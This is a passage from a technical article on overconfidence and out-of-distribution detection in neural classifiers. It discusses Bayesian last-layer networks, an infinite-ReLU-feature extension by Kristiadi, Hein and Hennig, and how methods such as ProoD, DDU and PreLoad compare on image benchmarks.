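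The proof covers only two classes. With more, the results for noise multiplied by 2,000 were mixed:

| Labelled data | Average confidence, ordinary | Average confidence, Bayesian last layer | AUROC, Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100% | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 27.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 99.9% |

The method failed for digits, though making all the layers Bayesian lowered confidence in that case to 55.6%. The fully Bayesian version took 151 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the Bayesian last layer and 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network. These tests may also overstate how well the method works, since it used uniform noise to choose how uncertain the weights should be.

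In the follow-up *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the remaining confidence to the finite number of ReLU features, which limits the variance of a logit to growing with the square of distance. They add a random function made from infinitely many ReLU features, with bends spaced all the way out to infinity. More features switch on as the input moves away, so the variance grows with the cube of distance, while the average logits stay the same.

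The table shows the difference for two classes, using the approximation above and invented numbers. At distance $\alpha$, the average logit gap is $5\alpha$, and its variance is $\alpha^2$ for the Bayesian last layer and $\alpha^2 + 0.1\alpha^3$ with the extension.

| $\alpha$ | Confidence, Bayesian last layer | Confidence, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.996 |
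| 100 | 0.9997 | 0.917 |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.563 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9997 | 0.506 |

The ratio inside $\sigma$ now shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence tends to exactly $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$, given two standard approximations for averaging over the weights. The table shows that confidence can be slow to reach this limit.

The extension has little effect near the data if it uses only the raw inputs, so Kristiadi and colleagues also apply it to the hidden layers. When they tuned it on noise images, average FPR95 fell from 24.8% to 3.6% for digits, but only from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 69.5% to 63.0% for CIFAR-100. This tuning also made the confidence on familiar images slightly less accurate. They attribute the trade-off to outliers so close to the training data that the added variance can't be high for them and low for the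 data.

The limit that a model's confidence approaches can matter at ordinary distances from the training data when a single input, such as time, keeps growing. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* reports that its forecasts reach their limiting distribution only a few years beyond the observed visits. For such inputs, whether confidence levels off at 0.55 or 0.99 affects real predictions.

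### Outliers close to the data

On images, the guarantees are of little help with the outliers that a classifier is likely to receive. Meinke and colleagues left CCU out of their comparison because earlier tests had shown that it was no better than Outlier Exposure unless the outliers were very far from the data, like uniform noise. ProoD's discriminator, used alone, separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 62.9%, so most of ProoD's performance on unaltered photographs comes from training its classifier on outliers.

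DDU and PreLoad both scored perfectly on distant inputs, but DDU accepted about six times as many outliers as PreLoad on the CIFAR-10 benchmarks. The ordinary reject class, which has no guarantee, matched PreLoad on those benchmarks.

An even simpler detector could reject any image with a pixel value below 0 or above 1. It would catch all the scaled noise and random directions in Rashid and colleagues' tests without rejecting any real images, but it would accept every photograph of an unfamiliar object.
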